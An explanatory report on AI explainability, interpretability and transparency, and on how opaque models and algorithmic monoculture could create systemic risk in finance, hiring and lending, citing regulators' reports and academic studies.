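# Explainability, transparency and systemic risk from AI systems

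## What do explainability, transparency and systemic risk mean?

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, set prices, look for fraud and advise their staff. Unlike older software, which followed rules written by programmers, many of these systems learn statistical patterns from data. This has often improved predictions, but it has also created a problem that regulators and researchers call opacity, meaning that users, the people affected and sometimes the developers cannot say why a system produced a given result.

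Regulators worry that opaque AI systems could harm individuals as well as whole markets or societies. An unexplained refusal is hard for a person to contest, and any unlawful discrimination behind it is hard to detect. Regulators also fear that an error could spread through many institutions before anyone notices it. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write cautiously that a lack of explainability "could potentially contribute to heightened systemic risk" in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Both "explainability" and "systemic risk" need care, because regulators, engineers and lawyers use them to mean different things.

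A loan application helps distinguish these terms. A bank runs the applicant's income, debts and repayment history through a model it bought from a software company, and refuses the loan because the resulting score is below the bank's cut-off. Under Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the system in its work.

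### Three questions about one refusal

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, for example why a bank's model turned down an applicant. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, in this case how it got from the application form to the score. Transparency is the disclosure of facts about the system, including whether the bank uses a model at all, who made it, what data went into it, how its maker tested it, and where it has failed.

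Every interpretable model is explainable, but not the other way round. Suppose the lender's model is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules. Anyone can follow the branches and see that it refused an applicant because their debts were above 40% of their income and they missed a payment last year. A deep neural network would instead pass the same inputs through layers of non-linear arithmetic. That arithmetic depends on thousands of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and often far more, and nobody can work out the reason for a refusal by reading them.

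An analyst can still study the network from outside by changing the inputs, watching how the score moves, and describing what seems to drive it. This description is called a post hoc explanation. It may be a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant earning £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. Either kind of explanation may fail to be faithful, that is, to reflect what actually produced the output. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write out reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. This text reads like an explanation, but it may not be faithful either.

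These are matters of degree. When a supervisor asks whether a model is explainable, the answer may only be "yes, to a certain extent", as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues put it, and how explainable a model must be depends on its use. They also cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at a time. By that measure, a decision tree with several hundred branches is interpretable in theory but hardly so in practice.

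A system can be transparent without being explainable or interpretable, and the reverse is also possible. The bank could publish its supplier's name, the training data and the error rates, and still not know why the model refused this applicant. It could also tell the applicant that the debts were too high without disclosing that a model made the decision. The difference matters because explanation and disclosure address different risks. An explanation of the refusal might expose a wrong figure in the applicant's file, but only disclosure would show an official worried about the whole credit market that thirty other lenders bought the same model. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but that outsiders will struggle to judge an opaque one at all.

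### The same words with their meanings swapped

The US standards agency NIST defines explainability and interpretability in almost exactly the reverse of the way Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do, as they acknowledge in a footnote. For NIST, explainability concerns the mechanisms underneath a system, or "how" it reached a decision, while interpretability concerns the meaning of the output, or "why" the system reached it. NIST is revising the framework that contains its definitions, so the wording may change.

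Other bodies define these terms differently. US banking regulators define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, defines it as how far someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is closer to what the BIS paper calls interpretability. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, focuses on whether the person affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it. Academic papers mostly use "interpretability" where policy documents use "explainability".

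A bank that promises an "explainable" credit model might meet that promise in one jurisdiction by giving the applicant a clear sentence, but in another it might have to explain how the model works. From here on, this report uses the terms as the BIS does.

### Where opacity comes from, and what a law can do about it

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, traced opacity to three causes, all of which can apply to the refused loan. The first is secrecy. The software company may keep its model private to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the score. The second is lack of technical knowledge. Most applicants and loan officers couldn't read the code even if the company published it. The third is the scale of the model and the way it learns. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions,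 whether or not the result makes sense to people, so even an expert with full access may find no reasons in it.

Language models are extremely large. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Such models also pick each word partly at random, so a lender that asked one to assess the same application twice could get two different answers.

In principle, a law can end secrecy by requiring disclosure, but legislators must then decide how much confidential business information companies have to reveal, and to whom. A law can do less about lack of knowledge. It can require plain-language notices or staff training, and the AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge that providers, deployers and affected people need. But teaching takes time, and few affected people, such as loan applicants, will want to study machine learning.

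A legal duty does not make a network with billions of parameters readable. A regulator who insists on readable models can only keep the unreadable ones out of certain uses, as some do. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells firms to treat a third-party model that they do not fully understand as unfit for purpose. Such a rule sacrifices whatever accuracy the excluded models would have added, so Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would sometimes allow a model with limited explainability and superior performance if the firm adds safeguards.

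Outsiders often find it hard to tell which cause is responsible. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the responding firms had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, because they relied on other companies' models. Some of that gap presumably comes from secrecy, and a better contract or a disclosure law could close that part. Some may come from the models' scale, in which case the supplier could explain little more.

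### Who wants the explanation

The applicant wants to know what to contest or change. A counterfactual explanation suits this purpose well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give an example in which the bank would have approved a mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. This explanation is short, and the applicant can understand it without knowing statistics.

The loan officer, by contrast, must decide whether to let the model's refusal stand, so the officer needs to know when to distrust the model. The model may have been trained on few self-employed applicants, for example, or this applicant's score may be just below the cut-off.

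The loan officer's institution also has a validator, who checks whether the model is sound and is independent of the team that developed it. Validation is part of model risk management, the rules by which banks and insurers document, validate and monitor the models they use. The validator needs a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour across all applicants, whereas the applicant needs a local one, which covers a single output.

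The supervisor, a public official, wants evidence that the bank understands and controls the systems it uses. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, examined explainability more closely where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. Its staff wanted to understand what drove an application's results and how it behaved under different conditions, so they could judge whether the results were plausible and robust.

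One text cannot serve all four audiences. The sentence about 15% less debt applies to a single file, so it doesn't tell the validator whether the model underrates a group such as young borrowers. A validation report that settled the question could run to hundreds of pages of statistics. Few applicants could use it, and some might use it to game the score. A shorter version would not solve the problem, because the bank would cut the test conditions and error rates that the supervisor needs. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors advises insurers to fit the depth of an explanation to its audience, and NIST recommends tailoring explanations to the user's role, knowledge and skill. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, most existing requirements on financial firms do not distinguish between audiences.

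### Two meanings of systemic risk

Systemic risk is an old and fairly settled term in finance. Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010, which created the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the EU's financial system, defines it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the wider economy. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Board's scientific advisers, traces it to externalities and spillovers, in which one institution's trouble spreads to others. Even a small event can start a crisis when many institutions share the same exposure or depend on one another.

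The AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products built on the model. It does not have to threaten banks. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples that include major accidents, disinformation, help with biological weapons,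 offensive hacking and models that copy themselves.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, distinguishes systemic risk in finance from systemic risk in the Act by where the risk arises. In finance, it arises inside the system, from the ties between institutions and markets. The Act's version also covers harm that arises from a model's interaction with society, such as damage to democratic processes. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which sorts such harms into 13 categories, also acknowledges that this usage differs from the financial one.

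Carey goes further and argues that the Act's category is mostly a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and that it lets model providers decide much of its content. This is a fair criticism of the definition. A bank supervisor can study the 2008 crisis to see what financial systemic risk looks like, whereas Carey describes the risks of general-purpose models as speculative and diffuse. A vague category may still be better than none when the possible harms are this large, and Carey does not suggest leaving the models unregulated.

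The loan model shows how a risk can be systemic in one sense only. Suppose most lenders in a country buy the same credit-scoring model, and it is too generous to one type of borrower. The lenders all lend too much to the same people, and when those people default together, every lender loses money at once. That is a systemic risk in the financial sense but not under Article 3(65), because a model that can only score credit is not a general-purpose model. The Act covers credit scoring under its rules for high-risk systems instead. A leading language model that could help someone make a biological weapon poses a systemic risk under the Act even if it never affects a bank.

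The two definitions of systemic risk can overlap. If hundreds of banks built their lending tools on the same leading language model, a flaw in that model might count under both. If a single bank's faulty model wrongly refused loans to ten thousand people, the harm would be serious but not systemic under either definition.

### Monoculture and overreliance

Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations rely on the same model, or on models similar enough to make the same errors. This is close to the definition in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Researchers disagree about how much harm it does. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can worsen decisions overall even when it is the more accurate choice for each user alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and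 Raghavan, 2026) rejects the most common objection, that monoculture shuts more people out of every opportunity.

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, as when the loan officer accepts a mistaken refusal that checking the file would have corrected. Underreliance is the opposite error, in which the officer overrides the model when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore treats reliance as appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

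## How could models that nobody can explain destabilise the financial system?

When an AI system wrongly refuses one applicant, the bank loses a customer. An error can threaten the whole financial system only if it reaches a part that is already fragile. Cecchetti and colleagues, writing for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, group these weak points into five sources of systemic risk and ask which of them AI could make worse. Opacity is part of their answer, but how much it matters depends on the kind of opacity.

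### The five sources

Liquidity mismatch is the most prominent of the five. A bank owes its depositors money on demand but has put most of that money into long-term loans, which it cannot quickly turn back into cash. Depositors normally don't examine the bank's loans, because deposit insurance and regulation give them little reason to. Economists call such deposits information-insensitive. If something makes depositors worry, the deposits become information-sensitive, everyone asks for their money at once, and even a bank with good loans can fail.

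Common exposure means that many institutions face the same danger, such as a wave of mortgage defaults, so a modest shock hurts all of them. Interconnectedness means that institutions are linked by contracts, so losses can pass along a chain of lenders or spread from one large firm to the many smaller ones that deal with it. Lack of substitutes means that very few companies supply a critical service. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024. Leverage means funding investments with debt. In a boom, rising prices make collateral more valuable and borrowing easier, which pushes prices up further, and in a bust the process reverses.

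### Three kinds of opacity in one table

Cecchetti and colleagues then list eleven features of today's AI and mark which of the five sources each could create or amplify. Many of the features have little to do with explanation, such as speed, criminal use, unsettled legal liability and hallucination (false output that looks plausible). But three are forms of opacity.

| Feature of AI | What it covers | Sources of systemic risk it feeds |
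|---|---|---|
| Monitoring challenges | Developers, users and authorities struggle to follow what a complex system is doing | All five |
| Opacity and concealment | People can hide their activity behind systems that are hard to understand, and staff may use AI without permission or without knowing it | Liquidity mismatch, common exposure, interconnectedness |
| Complexity that makes AI inscrutable | Almost nobody can explain why a system produced a particular output | Liquidity mismatch |

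Of these features, inscrutability is the closest to a lack of explainability, and it ties with untested legal status for contributing to the fewest sources of systemic risk. Concentration among AI providers and uniformity among their models each contribute to four. In the abstract of a January 2026 policy note summarising their work, Cecchetti and colleagues listed five features that could amplify risk, including monitoring challenges but not inscrutability or concealment.

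These counts are a poor guide to danger. They record whether Cecchetti and colleagues judged that a link exists, and the group warns that they do not measure its strength. A feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four. The features also overlap, because the group attributes the monitoring challenges to the complexity of AI models, which also makes the models inscrutable. If they had merged those two rows, inscrutability would have ranked first.

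It still makes sense to keep the rows apart. A supervisor may fail to monitor a model because nobody understands it, or because nobody has told the supervisor who uses it. Cecchetti and colleagues worry about indirect exposures that pass through "clients of clients of clients". A register of who uses which model might reveal these exposures, but a better explanation of any one model's output would not.

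### Hidden exposures

To explain concealment, Cecchetti and colleagues draw an analogy with AIG, the American insurance group that the US government rescued in September 2008. AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage-linked debt, and many institutions had come to depend on its ability to pay. Low transparency hid most of these exposures. Even firms that had contracts with AIG knew only what it had promised them, not what it had promised others. Once AIG was in difficulty, its counterparties hurried to close their positions.

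The instability would start with many firms relying on AI models whose outputs are hard to understand. Some people would use that difficulty to hide what they were doing. For instance, a trading desk could take on more risk than it admits and attribute its positions to a model that its managers cannot question. Other firms would then build up claims on that desk, or copy its bet, without seeing how large the total exposure had become. A loss would eventually reveal part of that exposure. Since no counterparty could tell how exposed the others were, each would have reason to sell first, and their combined selling would spread the loss.

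The analogy fits secrecy better than it fits inscrutable models. AIG's counterparties lacked figures that AIG could have compiled and a regulator could have demanded. They could not have learned the total from an explanation of how AIG had priced one contract. If AI makes concealment easier, the most direct remedy is to disclose positions and the models behind them.

### A run after someone finds a flaw

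Cecchetti and colleagues draw only one link from inscrutability to systemic risk, and it works differently. Firms take positions based on a model's output. Then the model behaves unexpectedly, or someone discovers a flaw in its code. Because nobody understands the model well enough to say which outputs are wrong, people rush to exit every position that depended on it.

An example shows why a small flaw could do this much damage. Suppose a hundred banks each hold £100 million of loans, funded with £97 million of overnight borrowing and £3 million of capital from shareholders. They all used the same scoring model to choose borrowers. The model's maker then announces that the model overrated some of them. The flaw will in fact cause losses in five of the banks' loan pools, at £20 million each. The total loss is £100 million, which is 1% of all the loans and a third of the banks' combined capital.

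If the banks can trace the flaw, their lenders soon learn which five pools are bad. Five banks fail and the other ninety-five carry on. If nobody can trace it, each overnight lender faces a one in twenty chance that its bank is insolvent. The interest on one night's loan is far too small to cover that risk, so lenders withdraw from all hundred banks. The banks must then sell their loans to buyers who have the same doubts. Once prices have fallen by more than 3%, even the banks with sound loans are insolvent.

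The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes a related problem in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It says that users of a model with limited explainability may struggle to diagnose and correct serious errors quickly, and that such errors may be more likely in a crisis. Unlike in the AIG case, the lack of an explanation directly causes the damage here. A firm that cannot repair its model may have to switch it off. The Board warns that market stress could deepen if many firms used their "kill switches" at the same time.

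Human psychology could make the run faster. In the research that Cecchetti and colleagues review, people are slow to trust algorithms, tend to trust them blindly once they do, and, after seeing a mistake, abandon them more quickly than they would abandon a person.

A bank could often trace the flaw without understanding the model, although the example assumes otherwise. It could score its loans again with a corrected model, or check borrowers' incomes against their bank statements. But that might take days or weeks, and overnight lenders decide by the next morning. So the danger depends on how quickly a firm can locate an error, and explaining the model is only one way to do that. Cecchetti and colleagues give no example of a run that began this way.

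### The theory that opacity keeps banks stable

There is also a respectable argument that opacity prevents runs. *Banks as Secret Keepers* (Dang, Gorton, Holmström and Ordoñez, 2017) makes it for bank debt, not AI. It argues that people use deposits as money because everyone accepts them at face value without investigating the bank. Banks protect this acceptance by keeping detailed information about their loans secret. If the information came out, the value of deposits would fluctuate with the news, and they would work less well as money.

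In a simplified version of the argument, a claim on a bank pays £100 if the bank's loans are good and £80 if they are bad, and the chance that they are bad is *q*. A buyer who knows nothing more will pay the average value, 100 − 20*q*. A buyer who checks the loans first can refuse the claim if they are bad, and so avoids overpaying by 20(1 − *q*). This happens with probability *q*, so the check is worth 20*q*(1 − *q*) on average. People will check only if it costs less than that.

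In calm times *q* might be 1%, which makes a check worth about 20p. If the loans are so opaque that checking costs 50p, nobody checks, and the claim trades freely because no buyer fears that the seller knows more. If a disclosure rule then cuts that cost to 10p, checking becomes worthwhile. Buyers who check turn down the bad claims, and the others start to fear being left with them. The rule makes the claim harder to trade even though the loans are no worse.

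Opacity gives this protection only while doubts are small. If bad news raises *q* to 5%, as in the example of the hundred banks, a check is worth 95p, and people will pay 50p for it or stay away. Two of the same economists, Gorton and Ordoñez, examined the downside of the calm years in *Collateral Crises* (2014). While nobody checks, borrowers with poor collateral can get loans too. The system grows more fragile, until even a small shock can make lenders start checking and cause a crisis.

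The warning about public announcements applies to models as well as balance sheets. A regulator that published a flaw in a widely used scoring model would raise *q* for every bank that used it, including those with sound loans. The worst case would be revealing a flaw when nobody can tell which loans it affected. Authorities therefore have a reason to locate an error before they publicise it, if they have the time.

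The theory is less reassuring when nobody can explain the bank's model. The bank in *Banks as Secret Keepers* has examined its loans and chooses not to publish what it found. A bank that relies on an inscrutable model may not know why it made its loans, so there may be no informed party for depositors to rely on. Depositors also stay calm partly because they assume a supervisor is looking after the bank's health, and a supervisor needs information to do that.

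The theory is also about safe, money-like debt. It gives no reason to withhold information from investors in a fund that trades shares on a model's signals, since nobody expects such a fund to hold a fixed value. It also gives no reason to avoid explaining a model confidentially to a bank's validators or supervisor. At most, it supports caution about what the public learns and when.

### How much weight the authorities give it

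Official bodies mostly treat poor explainability as something that makes other problems worse. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board identified four AI-related vulnerabilities: dependence on a few outside suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyber attacks, and model risk, which is the risk of harm from faulty or misused models. The Board includes limited explainability under model risk, which it expects to rise at firms without robust governance of their AI. It adds that poor explainability can amplify market correlations, and that firms may struggle to find independent validators who know enough to challenge a complex model.

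In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, a post on the International Monetary Fund's blog, Adrian (2026) similarly says that opaque models make it harder for authorities to explain market behaviour under stress and to detect new risks. But Adrian's main systemic worry about financial infrastructure is that many institutions share a few cloud, data and model providers.

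When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms in 2024 how well they understood the AI they used, about half reported only a partial understanding and 34% said they understood it completely, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Yet 81% of the firms already using AI applied some method of explaining it, most often a form of feature attribution. Having these methods evidently doesn't guarantee understanding, though the firms may not have applied them to the models they understood least.

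The two authorities repeated the exercise for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). AI adoption had reached 86% (Jakubowski, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, 2026), and third-party AI was present in 53% of the systems that firms rated most important (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety, according to a Chinese news article (凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026).

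These figures do not show that understanding has declined since 2024, because the 24% refers only to third-party systems. The 2026 results are also self-reported, by about a hundred firms. Even so, 81% is a high share, and suppliers could partly solve the problem it points to by disclosing more about how they test their models. The Bank and the Prudential Regulation Authority have told ministers that AI is a supervisory priority for 2026, according to *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

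Danielsson (2025), an economist at the London School of Economics, takes a bleaker view in the lecture *AI and financial stability*. When a shock arrives, each institution can either run, by selling assets and calling in loans, or stay. Running is right only if a crisis follows, so each institution tries to guess what the majority will do and do it first. If AI systems stay, they will buy while prices are low and calm the market. If they run, a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

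A readable program with the same goal would run just as fast, so that argument does not depend on the models being inexplicable. Opacity matters because the central bank wants to predict how the models will react, which Danielsson doubts it can do. He estimates that crises strike about once in 43 years, so the models have few to learn from, and nobody sees how they will react until the stress arrives. Danielsson calls this "wrong way risk" because AI has the least to learn from in the situations where people need it most.

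Danielsson also thinks that asking a model afterwards why it acted won't help much, because such explanations are partial and often misleading. Danielsson concludes that black-box AI in finance is inevitable and that authorities should stop demanding the impossible. "Inevitable" seems too strong, given that some regulators, such as the Emirati central bank, already keep poorly understood models out of certain uses. Danielsson would probably reply that promises never to use AI for some task lose credibility once AI makes the task much cheaper. There is little evidence yet on whether regulators will keep their restrictions when that happens.

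Most of the proposed remedies would work whether or not anyone can explain the models. Cecchetti and colleagues think existing tools are probably sufficient if regulators recalibrate them. They propose adjusting the capital and liquid assets that banks must hold, making wider use of circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price move, and labelling financial products that use AI. Danielsson wants central banks to commit in advance to lending or buying assets when prices fall by a set amount, so that trading systems have less to gain from a collapse. A badly designed commitment could also encourage reckless bets.

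### Whether it has happened

None of these authorities has traced a financial crisis to an AI model that nobody could explain. Cecchetti and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that it was too early to tell what AI might bring. In July 2026, Adrian still described crashes caused by many AI systems reacting in parallel as a future possibility.

The fullest account of the evidence is the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The Board found little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. It did cite a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volumes, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that investors were already using ChatGPT to trade in 2024, but does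 not show that it could cause a crash.

The lack of known cases may be partly because firms have given AI little freedom to act. In the 2026 British survey, 80% of firms used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, but 凤凰网 reports that only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Authorities may also be missing smaller incidents. Fewer than half of the 28 responses to the Financial Stability Board's survey of its members came from bodies that collected monitoring data on AI every year. None collected it more often, and few gathered anything on market correlations. The absence of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that opaque models are safe.

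Older episodes show that automated trading can do damage even when its users can explain it. Danielsson lists portfolio insurance among the causes of the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. To limit losses, users of this strategy sold as prices fell. They could have explained every sale, but other traders could not see how much of this selling was still to come. Computerised trading has since contributed to several flash crashes, including one in May 2010, but Cecchetti and colleagues note that prices quickly recovered and few institutions suffered.

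An authority worried about a repeat of 1987 would therefore want to know how many firms follow the same strategy, which depends on disclosure. The Financial Stability Board suggests counting the firms that use each popular pre-trained model, along with the data behind it. It offers this only as a proxy, because direct indicators, such as stress test results or a measure of how AI models interact, are not yet available.

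## How could opaque AI spread harm across society outside finance?

Harm can spread among employers, hospitals and public agencies when many of them buy the same model, buy different models that make the same mistakes, or pass one model's output to each other. They do not owe one another money as banks do, so one can make a serious mistake without causing others to fail. Opacity can let the harm continue for longer before anyone notices, though it is unclear how much this delay matters compared with the number of people a model reaches.

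### What the lists of causes contain

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* identifies 13 categories of risk to society, including discrimination, damage to democracy, concentration of power and loss of control over AI. It also lists 50 possible sources of these risks. The taxonomy is based on 86 documents, selected by screening 1,781 from academic databases.

Several of the 50 sources are forms of opacity or consequences of it. "Opaque AI networks" are so complex that people struggle to predict and manage their behaviour. A "complexity-induced knowledge gap" makes it hard to demonstrate a harm or to show that an AI system caused it. "Unclear attribution" arises when several AI components interact and nobody can pinpoint which one caused the harm. The list also includes monoculture and dependence on particular providers.

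The list shows that academics discuss these sources, not that the sources cause harm. The researchers call their work "purely descriptive" and did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. They listed the sources alphabetically, so opaque networks have the same standing as AI that develops its own motives. They did a rapid review, and many of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed. They promised a more thorough version, but the paper's online record shows only the submission of 24 November 2024.

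Recital 110 of the AI Act lists factors that influence systemic risk, but opacity is not among them. The factors are a model's capabilities, reach, reliability, fairness, security and autonomy, its access to tools, how its provider releases it, and the possibility of removing its guardrails.

That omission means less than it might seem to, because the recital's list ends with "and other factors" and recitals impose no duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the Act, lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the potential sources of systemic risk. But it leaves opacity out of a separate list of features that characterise systemic risks, such as growing with a model's reach, moving fast or being hard to reverse. Opacity is also not among the four risks (mass-casualty weapons,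 loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation) that the chapter specifies for every developer who signs up.

A developer who follows the code should therefore ask whether opacity might contribute to a risk such as loss of control, but need not treat a model as dangerous merely because nobody can explain it. This seems sensible, since an unexplainable model does no harm if nobody uses it. The larger gap here is that the code doesn't cover a model that can only screen job applicants, however many employers use it, just as it doesn't cover a credit-scoring model.

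### Why each firm's best choice can be worse for all

The theory of monoculture is also most developed for hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

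A toy example, simpler than theirs, shows what can go wrong. Ann would be worth £100,000 to either firm, Ben £20,000 and Cal nothing. An evaluator ranks the three either correctly or in exactly reverse order. Humans get the order right 70% of the time and the algorithm 80%.

| What the firms use | Average value of the person each firm hires |
|---|---|
| Both use humans | £51,300 each |
| One uses the algorithm, the other a human | £58,200 with the algorithm, £48,200 with the human |
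| Both use the algorithm | £50,000 each |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Both then end up £1,300 worse off than if they had kept using human recruiters. When the algorithm's shared ranking is backwards, the firms hire Cal and Ben but not Ann. Two recruiters working independently both get the order backwards only 9% of the time, so one of the firms hires Ann 91% of the time, compared with 80% when both use the algorithm.

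This result depends on Ann being worth far more than Ben. If Ben were worth £60,000, both firms would do better with the shared algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two similar conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leads them to hire worse people overall.

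This argument does not depend on opacity. Both firms know exactly how accurate each method is, so a perfect explanation of the algorithm would not change either firm's choice. The loss also occurs without any sudden failure.

The welfare loss from algorithmic monoculture may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper limit on this loss for one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare there. The maximum loss in other models of monoculture is still unknown.

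### Five employers and one model

A small overall loss can still fall very unevenly. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model, and it gives each applicant the same result every time, the chance is 1 in 10.

If 100,000 good applicants apply to all five employers, the employers make 50,000 wrongful rejections whether their errors are independent or come from a shared model. With independent errors, the rejections fall on about 41,000 people, and only one of them is rejected by every employer. With the shared model, every employer rejects the same 10,000 people. An auditor who checked any one employer would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

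Each employer could also explain its refusal truthfully without revealing the pattern. An applicant who got five letters mentioning a gap in their work history might reasonably conclude that five employers had each objected to it. If each letter also named the model, the applicant could see that there had been only one judgement. Hedden and Raghavan retell a real case of this kind described by the writer Cathy O'Neil. Kyle Behm was rejected repeatedly before learning that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

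Naming the model is not always enough to reveal shared errors. Suppose the five employers use models from five different suppliers, and the models all wrongly reject the same 2% of good applicants but otherwise make independent errors. Each model still rejects 10% of good applicants, but all five reject about 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times the rate if all errors were independent. The letters would name five different models, so only someone who compared the models' decisions on the same people would find the overlap.

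Hedden and Raghavan have a good objection to examples like this one. If the number of jobs is fixed, each employer that turns down a good applicant hires somebody else, so sharing a model changes which people end up without work, but not how many. One rejection also doesn't have to mean rejection everywhere, because a firm's second choice may be the best person left when the next firm hires.

The objection is weaker where there is no fixed number of places. A lender or a benefits agency may accept everyone who scores above a threshold, so refusing one person does not free a place for another. Hedden and Raghavan agree that, with a fixed threshold, more people would get through if firms used different algorithms. They reply that in hiring this would mean assuming extra jobs, but that reply applies less easily to loans or benefits.

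### How alike real models are

The best field evidence comes from pymetrics, a company whose models score job applicants on how they play a set of online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues made the same comparison for an earlier experiment, in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Those results closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

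Applicants rarely encountered exactly the same model twice, although 42 of the models served more than one company. Most of the overlap came from different models that one supplier had built on largely the same games. This resembles the case of the shared 2%, except that a list of suppliers would have revealed the overlap.

Bommasani and colleagues then had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant passed 52. But nobody applies for every job. If applicants chose among the kinds of jobs that similar people had applied for, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every one below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The records contain no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so we can't tell from them how many of the people rejected everywhere should have been accepted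 somewhere.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found in experiments that models trained on the same data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same individuals. Results were mixed for models built on a shared general-purpose model, because much depended on how developers adapted it.

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a test with four possible answers to each question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

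Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had decided independently. Some of the applicants left out may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation with a fixed number of jobs, firms that used language models hired best when they all used the latest ones, because the models' greater accuracy outweighed the drawback of their similarity. This is a reason not to apply Kleinberg and Raghavan's result too widely.

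*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had correlations of between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of this correlation may come from answers that had leaked into the training data. GPT-4o is now an old model, and if errors continue to converge as accuracy rises, the errors of today's leading models may be more similar.

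These figures are hard to interpret, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Two models may agree simply because some questions are easy and others are hard. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Each model is then right 70% of the time. From that figure alone, an analyst would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 58% of the questions. The true figure is 66%, even if their errors on each question are independent.

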